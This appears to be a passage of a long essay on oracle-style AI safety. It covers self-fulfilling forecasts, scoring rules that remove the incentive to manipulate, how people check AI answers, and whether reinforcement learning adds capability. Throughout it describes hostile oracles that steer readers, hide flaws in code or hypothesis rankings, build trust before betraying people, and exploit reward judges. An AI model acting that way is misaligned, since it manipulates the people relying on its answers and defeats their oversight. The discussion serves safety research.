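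Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Polymarket questions and later added 100,000 synthetic ones. The reward was the negative of the forecast's squared error. The model was trained on each question once, in date order, with news headlines from before the forecast date. On 1,265 later questions, the average squared error of its combined forecasts was 0.190, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for Polymarket's own prices. The rewards depended on real outcomes, but the events were already over, so the model could not earn a reward by changing them.

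The same experiments show that overconfidence doesn't prove steering. With one standard method and no safeguards, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. The score-maximiser in the bank example also makes extreme forecasts, but this model had no influence over the outcomes. Turtel and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to a step that rescales the rewards for each question, which weakens the penalty for rare, large mistakes. When they removed that step, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%.

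*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train models on forecasts of events that have not happened yet. Every day the system collects events from 72 websites, writes about 2,000 questions and keeps 500. At 20:00 a model searches the web and makes its forecasts. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up the outcomes, calculates the rewards and updates the model. Three open models became more accurate and better calibrated over successive rounds. One sample question asks whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F, and a forecast cannot affect that temperature.

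Yet this loop has nearly everything the third kind of training needs. If a company ran it with the same algorithm on forecasts of share prices or elections, and let customers read the forecasts before the outcome, the model's reward would depend partly on what the customers did.

Han and colleagues also describe a live system from the company UniPat AI that uses a rubric to reward the forecasting process instead of the outcome. That removes the reward for changing events, though it may teach a model to produce reasoning that looks good to the grader. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports better results from rewarding a model for matching prices in busy prediction markets, because a single outcome is partly luck. This is safe when the prices are from the past. It could be riskier than using outcomes when the forecasts are published, since a price is often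 easier to move than an event, as with the bogus Kid Rock poll.

Selection after training could also matter. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that developers are likely to keep using whichever forecasters do best in contests, and that contests reward gambling. If ten questions all depend on a close election, a forecaster that treats one candidate's victory as certain has about an even chance of beating every honest rival. When forecasts are public, contests could also favour forecasters whose answers help make themselves true, even if every model learned from fixed records. Population-based training similarly favoured learners that made their own future easier.

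### Removing the incentive

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* calls an oracle consequence-blind if it chooses its prediction without considering any effect the prediction might have. Such an oracle treats the rest of the world as fixed whatever it predicts, so it sees only one prediction as right. But historical data don't determine whether training will produce a consequence-blind oracle, just as they don't determine an oracle's decision theory. A counterfactual oracle is close to consequence-blind, provided that its operators don't reword a question and ask it again after the answer is erased.

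The oracle could also predict what would happen if readers saw a much simpler forecaster's output instead of its own. If the simple forecaster in the bank example always outputs 20%, the oracle would report 15.8%, the true chance of a run if depositors saw 20%. When depositors read 15.8% instead, the true chance becomes about 13%. The oracle's answer is slightly wrong, but the oracle hasn't chosen between several self-fulfilling answers. Again, the difficulty is training a model to answer only this question.

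Hudson accepts that predictions will influence people and tries to ensure that the predictor gains nothing from that influence. The method applies when somebody chooses an action after reading a prediction for each option. Suppose a charity can fund project A, which has a 50% chance of success, or project B, which has a 25% chance. The predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If it is honest, the charity funds A and the predictor scores −0.69 on average. If it claims that A has only a 20% chance, the charity funds B and the predictor averages a higher score, −0.56, because B's result is easier to predict.

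Hudson adds a second predictor and subtracts its score from the first one's:

joint score of predictor 1 = S(p₁, q) − S(p₂, q)

Both predictions are for the project that the charity funds. If the second predictor honestly gives A a 50% chance, and the charity goes by the more favourable prediction for each project, the charity funds A. The dishonest predictor then scores −0.92 before the subtraction, so its joint score is −0.22 and the honest predictor's is +0.22. Getting the charity to pick a more predictable project would raise both predictors' scores before the subtraction, and the subtraction would cancel the gain.

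Hudson proves that if two or more predictors know the true probabilities, then in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the action they would prefer if they knew those probabilities too, and the predictions about that action are honest. A second theorem shows that any symmetric scoring rule with this property must be zero-sum. In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson deliberately trained predictors through their effect on the decision. Under ordinary scoring, they became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Under joint scoring, both accuracy and results kept improving. Joint scoring also reduced manipulation that models had already learned.

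The method protects only the choice that the predictions describe. A forecast that project A will probably fail might discourage its staff even after the charity has funded it. In Hudson's example, someone asks how much they would enjoy each restaurant but not each dish, so the predictor can still influence what they order. More detailed options help, and Hudson shows how to search a long list of them efficiently. But in a bank run, thousands of depositors react separately, and no single person chooses from a list.

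Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are very unlikely to arise by accident. This may be slightly too pessimistic, because a common reinforcement learning method has a similar effect. The model answers each question several times, four in one of Turtel and colleagues' set-ups, and the method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. With four answers, the adjusted reward is three-quarters of the difference between that answer's reward and the average of the other three. If a company released one answer and scored all four on the same outcome, any benefit from making the outcome more predictable would largely cancel. In the bank example, announcing 100% would score 0.892, while an unreleased answer of 90% would score slightly more, 0.894. But a released answer could still score higher than the others by moving the outcome closer to its own prediction and further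 from theirs, and Hudson's theorems don't cover this case. Turtel and colleagues trained their most accurate model with a different method, which subtracts a learned estimate of the reward. If that estimate doesn't change with the outcome, the benefit from making the outcome more predictable remains.

### Removing the choice

In Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI design, the predictor treats a released answer as an intervention. It estimates what would happen if something outside the model set the released answer to, say, 90%. Learning that the system had answered 90% would be different, because it would suggest that the system had seen signs of trouble at the bank. Each question about an intervention has a single answer, here f(90%), so the predictor itself never has to look for a fixed point.

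The scaffold can then compare the possible announcements. In the bank example, it would find that 10%, 60% and 90% would each come true if announced, and it would select 10% if it followed a written rule to choose the least harmful. If no announcement would come true, the scaffold could release the one that comes closest.

The rule still steers the world, since it picks an honest answer that makes a bank run less likely than another honest answer would. But people wrote the rule and can inspect it. The approach relies on good estimates of how readers would respond to forecasts nobody has announced, and a model can learn these only from how people responded to other forecasts.

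Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, tries to remove the oracle's choice among self-fulfilling predictions. He describes a founder who asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, which will affect how much money they provide and how hard everyone works. If the oracle announces 0.1, the probability of success becomes 0.1, and the same holds for 0.9. It also holds for 0.8, but that prediction is unstable, because announcing a slightly different figure would push the probability further from 0.8. By reporting any one of these numbers, the oracle chooses between possible futures for the founder, and her question gives it no basis for that choice.

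Heitzig also objects to asking what would happen if nobody read the answer. When the founder asked, she already knew she would read it, so the question describes a situation she was never in. In his worked example, her chance of success is 0.4 if the oracle declines to answer, but falls to about 0.31 if it reports 0.4. Heitzig is right that 0.4 is a poor forecast for someone who has just read it. An investor could still use it to judge how promising the company is apart from the effect of the oracle's opinion.

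His oracle reports a set of probabilities, C. Here f(C) is the chance of success after people read the whole set, and the set must satisfy

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

Readers may narrow the reported set C to any part C′ and act on that. The resulting probability must still lie in C, and every number in C must result from acting on some C′. Several sets may meet these conditions, but the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees a smallest one, which the oracle always reports. If the answer doesn't affect the outcome, this set contains only the ordinary probability.

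Suppose that the oracle may report only intervals, and that the reaction to an interval always falls within the range of reactions to the numbers in it. The oracle's answer about the start-up then runs from 0.1, the chance if it gives no answer, to 0.4, the figure the founder would reach by asking repeatedly. The interval leaves out 0.8 and 0.9 because someone who starts at 0.4 would never reach them.

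In Heitzig's full example, a wide range also unsettles the founder, so the smallest set covers 0.10 to about 0.26, with isolated points up to 0.40. A variant that must include every self-fulfilling answer gives 0.1 to 0.9, which treats those answers equally but gives the founder very little information. People still have to choose between these versions in advance, and Heitzig leaves open which is better. He also leaves open how to train the predictor to estimate reactions to sets that the oracle never reports, since those estimates can't be checked against outcomes.

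For the bank, the written rule in the Scientist AI design seems more useful than a wide set, because most people would prefer calm to panic if either answer would be true. A set makes more sense where people disagree about which outcome is better, as in an election.

### An experiment that could decide the matter

None of these experiments tests a language model on forecasts that can change the events it is predicting. Researchers could run such a test with a simulated bank whose depositors are other language models. They would divide copies of one forecaster into groups, training the first only on past runs, retraining the second after release, and training the third by reinforcement after release. They would also retrain a fourth group, but keep only the versions with the best live records.

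The test would need two kinds of bank, each with two stable honest answers. At the first kind, these might be 5% and 70%, which would make calm easier to predict. At the second, they might be 30% and 95%, which would make panic easier to predict. Ordinary retraining should settle on whichever answer the starting forecast leads to. A forecaster that steers for accuracy should favour 5% at the first kind and 95% at the second, wherever it starts, and may exaggerate both. Using both kinds of bank would distinguish steering from a general preference for high or low numbers. Randomly withholding some forecasts from the depositors, and telling the forecaster beforehand, would distinguish steering from the ordinary overconfidence that Turtel and colleagues found.

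The copies trained only on past bank runs matter most for the oracle proposal. If they shifted their forecasts to 5% and 95% after learning that depositors would read them, training on a fixed record would not be enough to make a predictor safe. If they didn't, researchers would have to repeat the test as models improved, because Krueger and colleagues' weaker recommenders also looked harmless.

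## Can people safely use answers they cannot fully check?

If developers can't rule out that a predictor steers its readers, the remaining safeguard is the person who reads each answer and decides what to do. The accepted answers are safer only if that person rejects a larger share of the bad answers than of the good ones. Suppose 10% of an oracle's answers are bad, and the reader rejects 70% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. About 3.6% of the accepted answers are then bad. If the reader rejects 30% of both, the share stays at 10%. If training has made bad answers look better than good ones, so that the reader rejects 10% of the bad and 30% of the good, the share rises to 12.5%.

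How well readers can tell the difference depends largely on what they can check.

| Best available check | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A program verifies it | A formal proof | The formal statement differs from what people meant, or people misread its importance |
| A cheap test | A short program, a pump | A fault that the test doesn't trigger |
| A costly trial | A new drug | Rare or delayed harm, and a long queue of things to try |
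| Living with the result | A pension reform meant to last 40 years | The evidence arrives after the harm |

### Proofs that a program can check

Lean is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier results by fixed rules, so persuasive writing can't get a flawed proof accepted. In November 2026 it certified a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009.

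The conjecture concerns polynomials whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose output lies between 0 and 1. According to the conjecture, if the output varies enough, at least one input must have a substantial influence on it. The chance that a quantum computer answers "yes" after reading its data T times is such a polynomial, with degree at most 2T. If the conjecture is true, an ordinary computer can keep reading the most influential remaining input until the answer is almost settled, and on most random data it needs only polynomially more reads than the quantum computer.

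PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) describes how the startup Physical Superintelligence found the proof with a research system running a non-public Anthropic model. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he had not yet understood the proof but believed it because Lean had certified it and other experts had worked through it. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, explained the argument in four main steps, with some help from Anthropic's public models. That help would be a weakness if their explanation were the only evidence that the proof is correct, because one company's models would have contributed to both the proof and the check.

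A Lean proof from a hostile AI would be as trustworthy as any other, provided that the checker works and the formal statement matches what people meant. People still have to read that statement and its definitions, but these are usually far shorter than the proof. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge obtained from Anthropic models is 17.4 million lines long. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take more than a year and a half.

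People can misunderstand a theorem even when its proof has a certificate. One computer scientist told his 137,000 followers on X that the Aaronson-Ambainis proof meant "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". But the proof doesn't affect the best-known quantum algorithm, which factors large numbers, or quantum simulations of physics and chemistry.

Even in mathematics, many AI answers come without certificates. OpenAI released 372 results in October 2026. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) noted that only some of them had certificates and that people had understood almost none of the proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent years trying to prove one of the results, and she compared the AI's proof to something "written by someone who's on psychedelics".

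### Tests, trials and the testing backlog

Outside mathematics, people can often check an answer with a quick test instead of a proof. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who chooses inputs to a formula on an oracle's advice and receives the output as a payoff. If the person can easily calculate the output, a hostile oracle can only waste a little of their time. But if the task is to design a cheap bridge, the oracle can suggest changes that look like improvements but introduce a hidden flaw.

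Software can contain hidden flaws in the same way. If a program fails on one input in a million, 10,000 random tests have about a 1% chance of finding the fault. More tests help catch honest mistakes, but a hostile author could make the program fail only when it receives one particular 40-digit number, which random testing would practically never produce.

Trials are slower and can miss rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients in a drug trial has a certain side effect, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 1,000, which would mean 10,000 cases among ten million users.

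When AI produces more ideas to try, testing them becomes the slow step. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI but spending substantial time verifying its outputs. Gamble (2026) reports in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that nearly half said their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing. These are the scientists' own impressions, and a longer list of ideas does no harm by itself.

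The safety problem lies in how people choose which of an AI's hypotheses to test. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month and its AI proposes thirty a month. After a year, 240 remain untested. If the AI ranks them, the staff will test the ones it ranks highest and learn nothing about the ones it wrongly ranked low. A hostile system could keep an unwelcome hypothesis at the bottom without making a claim that a test would refute. Testing some hypotheses at random would help, but it would use up some of the laboratory's limited tests.

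Scientists also don't question every answer. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) examined messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that they followed up on ChatGPT's output after about a third of requests, and more often when a request required greater expertise. They may have checked other answers outside the chat.

### Advice that people can test only by living with it

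Long-range policy advice is the hardest to check. Suppose a government asks an AI how to keep its pension system solvent until 2066. It can verify the arithmetic, compare the first few years with the forecast and try a new retirement rule in one region. None of this tests whether the plan will work in its fourth decade. By then births, wages and wars will also have affected the result, and nobody will know how another plan would have turned out.

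People who cannot check an AI's answer have to judge it mostly by the arguments for it, and AI can already influence those judgments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models instructed to change their minds about a political issue. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved participants' agreement with a position by 9.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move agreement by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. A month after one of the experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

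The models were less accurate when they were most persuasive. Under the most persuasive conditions, they made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation and 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. A participant therefore heard six or seven false claims instead of about one, and in a nine-minute conversation would have had about 24 seconds to check each claim. The number of claims mattered most for persuasion, and inaccuracy itself doesn't seem to have helped. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive.

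One of the study's methods closely resembles a planner that searches over ways to present its advice. A second model predicted how much each of at least 12 possible replies would change the participant's mind, and the system sent the reply with the highest score. Selecting replies only for persuasion made the open models 2.3 points more persuasive, but it also lowered the share of their claims that were accurate by 2.2 points.

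*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) found that AI conversations also shifted preferences between candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections, by more than video advertisements typically do. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and the models still made some inaccurate claims even when told to be truthful.

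An oracle should have no instruction to persuade anyone, so these experiments mainly show how little readers' own judgment protects them if training has selected answers for their effect. Perhaps few people would sit through such a conversation outside an experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues also found conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, which is a reason to limit an oracle to short answers without follow-up. But readers then couldn't ask about weak points in an answer.

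### When experts follow wrong advice

Professionals make similar mistakes in their own fields. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in ChatGPT's advice on three of the cases. These doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the others averaged 84.9%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If both groups did equally well on the unaltered cases, the errors lowered scores on the three altered cases by an average of about 28 points.

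*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after receiving suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

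Researchers planted far more errors in both studies than a good system would make, so the results don't show how often doctors go wrong in practice. They also compared wrong advice with correct advice rather than with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced diagnostic accuracy significantly below baseline. The review adds that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

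Skill in the task gives some protection against wrong suggestions. Very experienced radiologists were about 37 percentage points less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong than when it was correct, compared with about 60 points for inexperienced ones. The trial in Pakistan shows that a 20-hour course in how to use AI doesn't prevent doctors from being misled, but because all 44 doctors had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it makes this less common. Experience will help less if an oracle comes to know far more than any expert.

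Second opinions from other models look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested them with 72 doctors, who received ChatGPT advice containing planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average judgment of three models from different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial didn't test the rating and the benchmark figure separately.

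The value of extra models depends on how often they make the same mistakes. If three models each detect 80% of wrong answers independently, only 0.8% of wrong answers get past all three. But if 10% of wrong answers fall in a shared blind spot, about 10% get past all three, even though each model still detects 80%. Models trained on similar text may well share blind spots, and hostile models might cooperate.

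Asking an AI for its reasons can make people more accurate without clearly helping them reject its wrong answers. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. The researchers conclude that reasoning helps doctors notice errors. But when GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning followed it about 30% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% for those who saw only its diagnosis. Those who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses followed its wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time.

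GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, 80% of the time instead of 75%. On cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant advantage. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from better advice rather than better checking. GPT-4 wasn't trying to deceive anyone, whereas a hostile oracle would choose its reasons to convince the reader.

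### Choosing between honest and deceptive advisers

Miller and colleagues proposed studying hostile advice through chess, though they didn't run the experiment. Before each move, a player would receive advice from an oracle much stronger than the player. The oracle's goal would be for the player either to win or to lose, and the player would know only the probability of each goal. AI systems would first fill all the roles and learn by playing millions of games, and people could later take the player's place. One aim was to find how high the probability of a friendly oracle must be before players benefit from listening to it.

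In simple games, following an oracle's advice can be worthwhile even when the oracle is probably unfriendly. If a prize is behind one of 20 doors and the player has no other information, the advice is worth following whenever the chance that the oracle is friendly exceeds 5%. A chess player in a nearly hopeless position has a similar reason to listen. People in desperate situations may therefore take advice from a system they distrust, and they may be right to do so.

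Another of their games shows when a good record is no reason to trust an oracle. The player opens two doors, one after the other, and hears a suggestion before each. Suppose one door hides $100, another hides $10 and the rest hide nothing. A player who finds the $100 first can trust the next suggestion, because a hostile oracle wouldn't give away $100 to deprive the player of $10. Now suppose another door costs the player $1,000 if opened second. A hostile oracle would give away the $100 to get the player to open that door next. A player who was 90% sure at the start that the oracle was trustworthy should therefore still be only 90% sure after winning the $100, and would lose $91 on average by following the next suggestion. The player would need to be more than 99% sure to gain on average by following it.

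An oracle might answer a thousand checkable questions correctly before someone asks it for a pension plan. That record would be good evidence of its ability, but weak evidence of good intentions if the plan matters more to a hostile system than all the earlier answers together.

In 2023 a LessWrong user called Zane tried a version with human advisers and described the first game in *Deception Chess*. Alex played against a chess program with advice from Zane, who was honest, and two deceivers. Alex won, but afterwards put a 70% probability on one of the deceivers being the honest adviser. That deceiver had given mostly good advice to build trust before a planned betrayal, but the program played so badly that the chance never came. Zane recommended a strong pawn advance that looked like a sacrifice, and Alex rejected it as suspicious.

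Alex concentrated on judging the moves rather than the advisers, and found this much easier than finding good moves. That supports the oracle proposal, but the advisers weren't vastly better than Alex. In a second game, the player was new to chess and the advisers were much stronger. The honest adviser warned that a capture would be a terrible blunder, but the player was short of time, made it anyway and lost. This adviser had struggled to justify good moves to someone who could follow only a move or two ahead. Zane organized no more games, and two are too few to show how large a gap in skill people can manage.

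### How checking changes the safety objections

The objection from planning is much weaker when people can test an answer without trusting the search that found it, as they can with a proof or a pump. It still applies in full to a pension plan, because a summary of the plan may leave out the consequences that matter most.

Machine checking also weakens the objection that an answer could carry a hostile message, provided that only the machine reads the answer. A proof of 17.4 million lines is long enough to contain almost any message, but people who learn only that Lean accepted it receive a single bit, much as they would from a low-bandwidth oracle. They lose this protection once they study the proof for new ideas. Machine checking cannot protect people who ask for a complete solution to AI safety, because no program can check whether the solution would work.

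Checking a prediction's accuracy almost never reveals whether it was self-fulfilling. The grocer who compared a forecast of 50 loaves with the day's sales would have found a perfect match. To find out whether the forecast was affecting sales, the grocer would have to ignore it on randomly chosen days and see how many loaves customers wanted. A grocer can easily do this, but a country can't run its pension system for 40 years both with and without a forecast.

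The objection that Oracle and Tool AIs cannot compete gets stronger as AI gets faster, because people have more answers to check. Where answers are easy to check, a human reader adds little safety, since an agent can run Lean or a test suite itself. Human judgment matters most for expensive trials and long-range advice, where the experiments give the least reason to rely on it.

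## Does acting make an AI better at thinking?

People may accept slower work for the sake of safety, but they will be less willing to accept worse answers. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that tool AIs would work more slowly and also give worse answers, because a system that chooses its own data, computation and experiments learns more than one that only predicts.

"Acting" can mean being trained by reinforcement, where a model is rewarded for results. It can also mean taking actions during a task, such as searching the web before answering, or having a goal that outlasts the task, such as staying running until next week. These don't always go together. A model trained by reinforcement on maths problems may only write text, and a pure text predictor can run searches if a scaffold lets it. Defenders of oracles most want to avoid goals that outlast a task, so it matters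 whether the gains in ability depend on them.

### The forklift hypothesis

The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a rival view in *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023). He suggested that a large text predictor could add intelligence to whoever uses it, whether a person or another AI, just as a forklift adds strength to its driver without having plans of its own. Barak is much weaker than the strength athlete Olga Liashchuk, who can carry 300 kilograms for 24 metres in under 20 seconds, but with a forklift he is stronger than she is.

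Barak's reason was the amount of computation involved. A text predictor gets a correction for every word in trillions of words of text. A model that has to act and then wait for a reward can't get nearly as many. In a later discussion, Barak estimated that prediction accounted for 99.9% of the computation that went into a chatbot such as GPT-3.5, and called the rest a light adapter. He expected most of an agent's intelligence to come from the predictor inside it, though he didn't deny that agents would be useful or that people would build them.

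But a small share of the computation can produce a large share of the ability. Flight school is a small part of a pilot's education, yet the pilot couldn't land a plane without it. The hypothesis therefore depends on how much ability the light adapter adds.

### What reinforcement adds

Go is the clearest example supporting Gwern's argument. AlphaGo became superhuman through self-play, and its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. For comparison, Google DeepMind trained a similar network on experts' games. That network was better at predicting experts' moves, but AlphaGo Zero beat it at Go. However, Go is an unusually favourable case because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and the rules determine who has won.

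Language models have made similar gains in mathematics. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI 2025) describes training a text predictor by reinforcement learning without first showing it any human reasoning. The model, called R1-Zero, wrote 16 answers to each question. A program rewarded answers for a correct final result and for the right format, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. R1-Zero learned to write longer solutions, check its work and try other approaches. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, its average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each question raised the score to 86.7%.

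R1-Zero's training used 10,400 steps with 32 questions each and about 5.3 million answers in all, a tiny number compared with the words a predictor learns from. Barak may be right about where the computation goes, but this adapter multiplied the AIME score by five.

The model achieved this without acting in the outside world. It wrote text, and a program compared the result with a stored answer. This kind of reinforcement seems compatible with the consequence-invariant training that Bengio and colleagues propose for Scientist AI, because no reward depended on how an answer affected its readers.

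DeepSeek-AI had more trouble rewarding general helpfulness, because a second model had to judge it and the main model could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. DeepSeek-AI therefore used these rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, and didn't use a model to judge reasoning problems at all.

### What the base model could already do

A higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a model can solve new problems. It may only solve familiar ones more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt was correct. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then

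chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of 90 problems in a set of 100, and no chance of solving the other 10. After reinforcement learning, the model has an 80% chance per attempt on each of 70 problems and no chance on the other 30. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves 4.5 problems on average and the trained model solves 56. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves all 90, while the trained model solves only 70.

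Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each. In another experiment, training raised first-attempt success on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share the model could solve within 256 attempts. They concluded that reinforcement learning mostly made the model better at finding solutions it could already produce.

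Critics replied that giving a model many attempts also gives it many chances to guess the answer. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) makes this objection about problems with numerical answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that made 1,024 random guesses at each problem would "solve" about 64% of them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an answer only if the reasoning is also correct. By that measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model kept its high scores while its base model lost many of its apparent successes, although training brought no improvement on one of the five benchmarks.

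Guessing can't explain the whole result. The base models also caught up in programming, where a program almost never passes a full set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to 25 of its hardest maths problems, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

Later work suggests that training can produce gains that the usual method obscures. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that developers often sample only eight answers per problem. If one of the eight is correct, the model would almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts without more training. Further training on that problem can't increase the number of problems solved within 256 attempts, but it keeps narrowing the range of solutions the model tries. On two hard benchmarks,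 training from the fifth pass through the data to the twentieth raised first-attempt success only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while success within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When the researchers trained only on problems where all eight answers had failed, success within 256 attempts rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

A little imitation also helps. If all of a model's answers to a problem fail, they earn the same reward, so the common method that DeepSeek-AI used has nothing to reinforce. Cai, Fang and colleagues therefore gave models a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems near the limit of their ability, then applied reinforcement learning (*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, 2026). After three rounds of this, the models solved on average 9.8 percentage points more problems within 256 attempts than the base models did.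 With ordinary reinforcement learning, they solved 0.5 points fewer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise argues that ordinary reinforcement learning, without exploration from outside, mainly changes how often a model uses solutions it can already produce.

Most of these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. At that size, the results fit Barak's hypothesis fairly well, since the predictor can already produce most of the solutions and reinforcement makes it produce them reliably. The balance could be different in the largest systems.

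Reliability matters more when nobody can check the answers. In the example above, the base model needs 20 attempts on average to solve a problem that the trained model solves in 1.25, so it uses about 16 times as much computation if the attempts are equally long. That may be acceptable for a formal proof, because Lean can identify a correct attempt. But nobody can tell which of 20 pension plans is right, so a model with a 5% chance of being right is useless for that task.

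The model people use also doesn't have to be trained by reinforcement learning itself. Yue and colleagues found that a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written solutions could solve problems its base model couldn't. The small model learned by predicting text, though it needed a teacher that had learned by reinforcement. A developer could build an oracle this way, but the oracle might pick up other traits from its teacher along with mathematical skill.

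### What models gain by acting during a task

Some questions require more than one look-up. To find the nationality of a film's director, a model that doesn't know the film has to find out who directed it and then search for that person. If the model can search only once per attempt, making many attempts doesn't help much.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 questions of this kind, with up to five rounds of interaction per attempt and 64 attempts per question. The original model solved 77. After reinforcement learning on 200 other questions, it solved 81. When trained instead to imitate expert searches on those same questions, it solved 73. On maths problems without a search tool, the model solved 84 both before and after reinforcement learning on search questions.

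The gain of four questions is weak evidence, since the trained model solved five new questions and missed one it had solved before training, which could easily be chance. The comparison with imitation is stronger evidence, because the model trained by reinforcement solved nine questions that the one trained by imitation missed, and the reverse happened only once. The improvement came mainly from how the model used the information it found, and less from what it searched for.

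In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied what models learn from tasks with many steps. The trained models beat the base models no matter how many attempts both had. But the advantage shrank when each attempt was limited to a few steps, and on some tasks it disappeared or reversed.

They then put the trained and base versions of a 4-billion-parameter model in the same situations and compared their next steps. The trained version chose the better step in only 46.8% of situations in a programming task and 42.8% in a simple navigation game. Just after a mistake, however, it chose the better step about two-thirds of the time. When both versions started from the same mistakes in the programming task, the trained version succeeded in 38.5% of cases, compared with 22.9% for the base version.

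A model can therefore become much better at long tasks without choosing better individual steps. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets 10% of them wrong. If any error ruins the task, it succeeds about 12% of the time. If it repairs three-quarters of its errors, it succeeds about 60% of the time. With the same repair rate, it would succeed about 54% of the time even if it got 12% of the steps wrong.

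This fits Soares's claim that long tasks require a system to keep returning to its target after setbacks. It gives less support to the idea that acting improves thinking in general. An oracle that gives a single answer can't repair it in later steps, so it might gain little from such training. But Zhu and colleagues reduced the disadvantage by varying the number of steps allowed during training. The model then did better with both few steps and many, and the quality of its individual steps declined less.

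### Predictors that lead without acting

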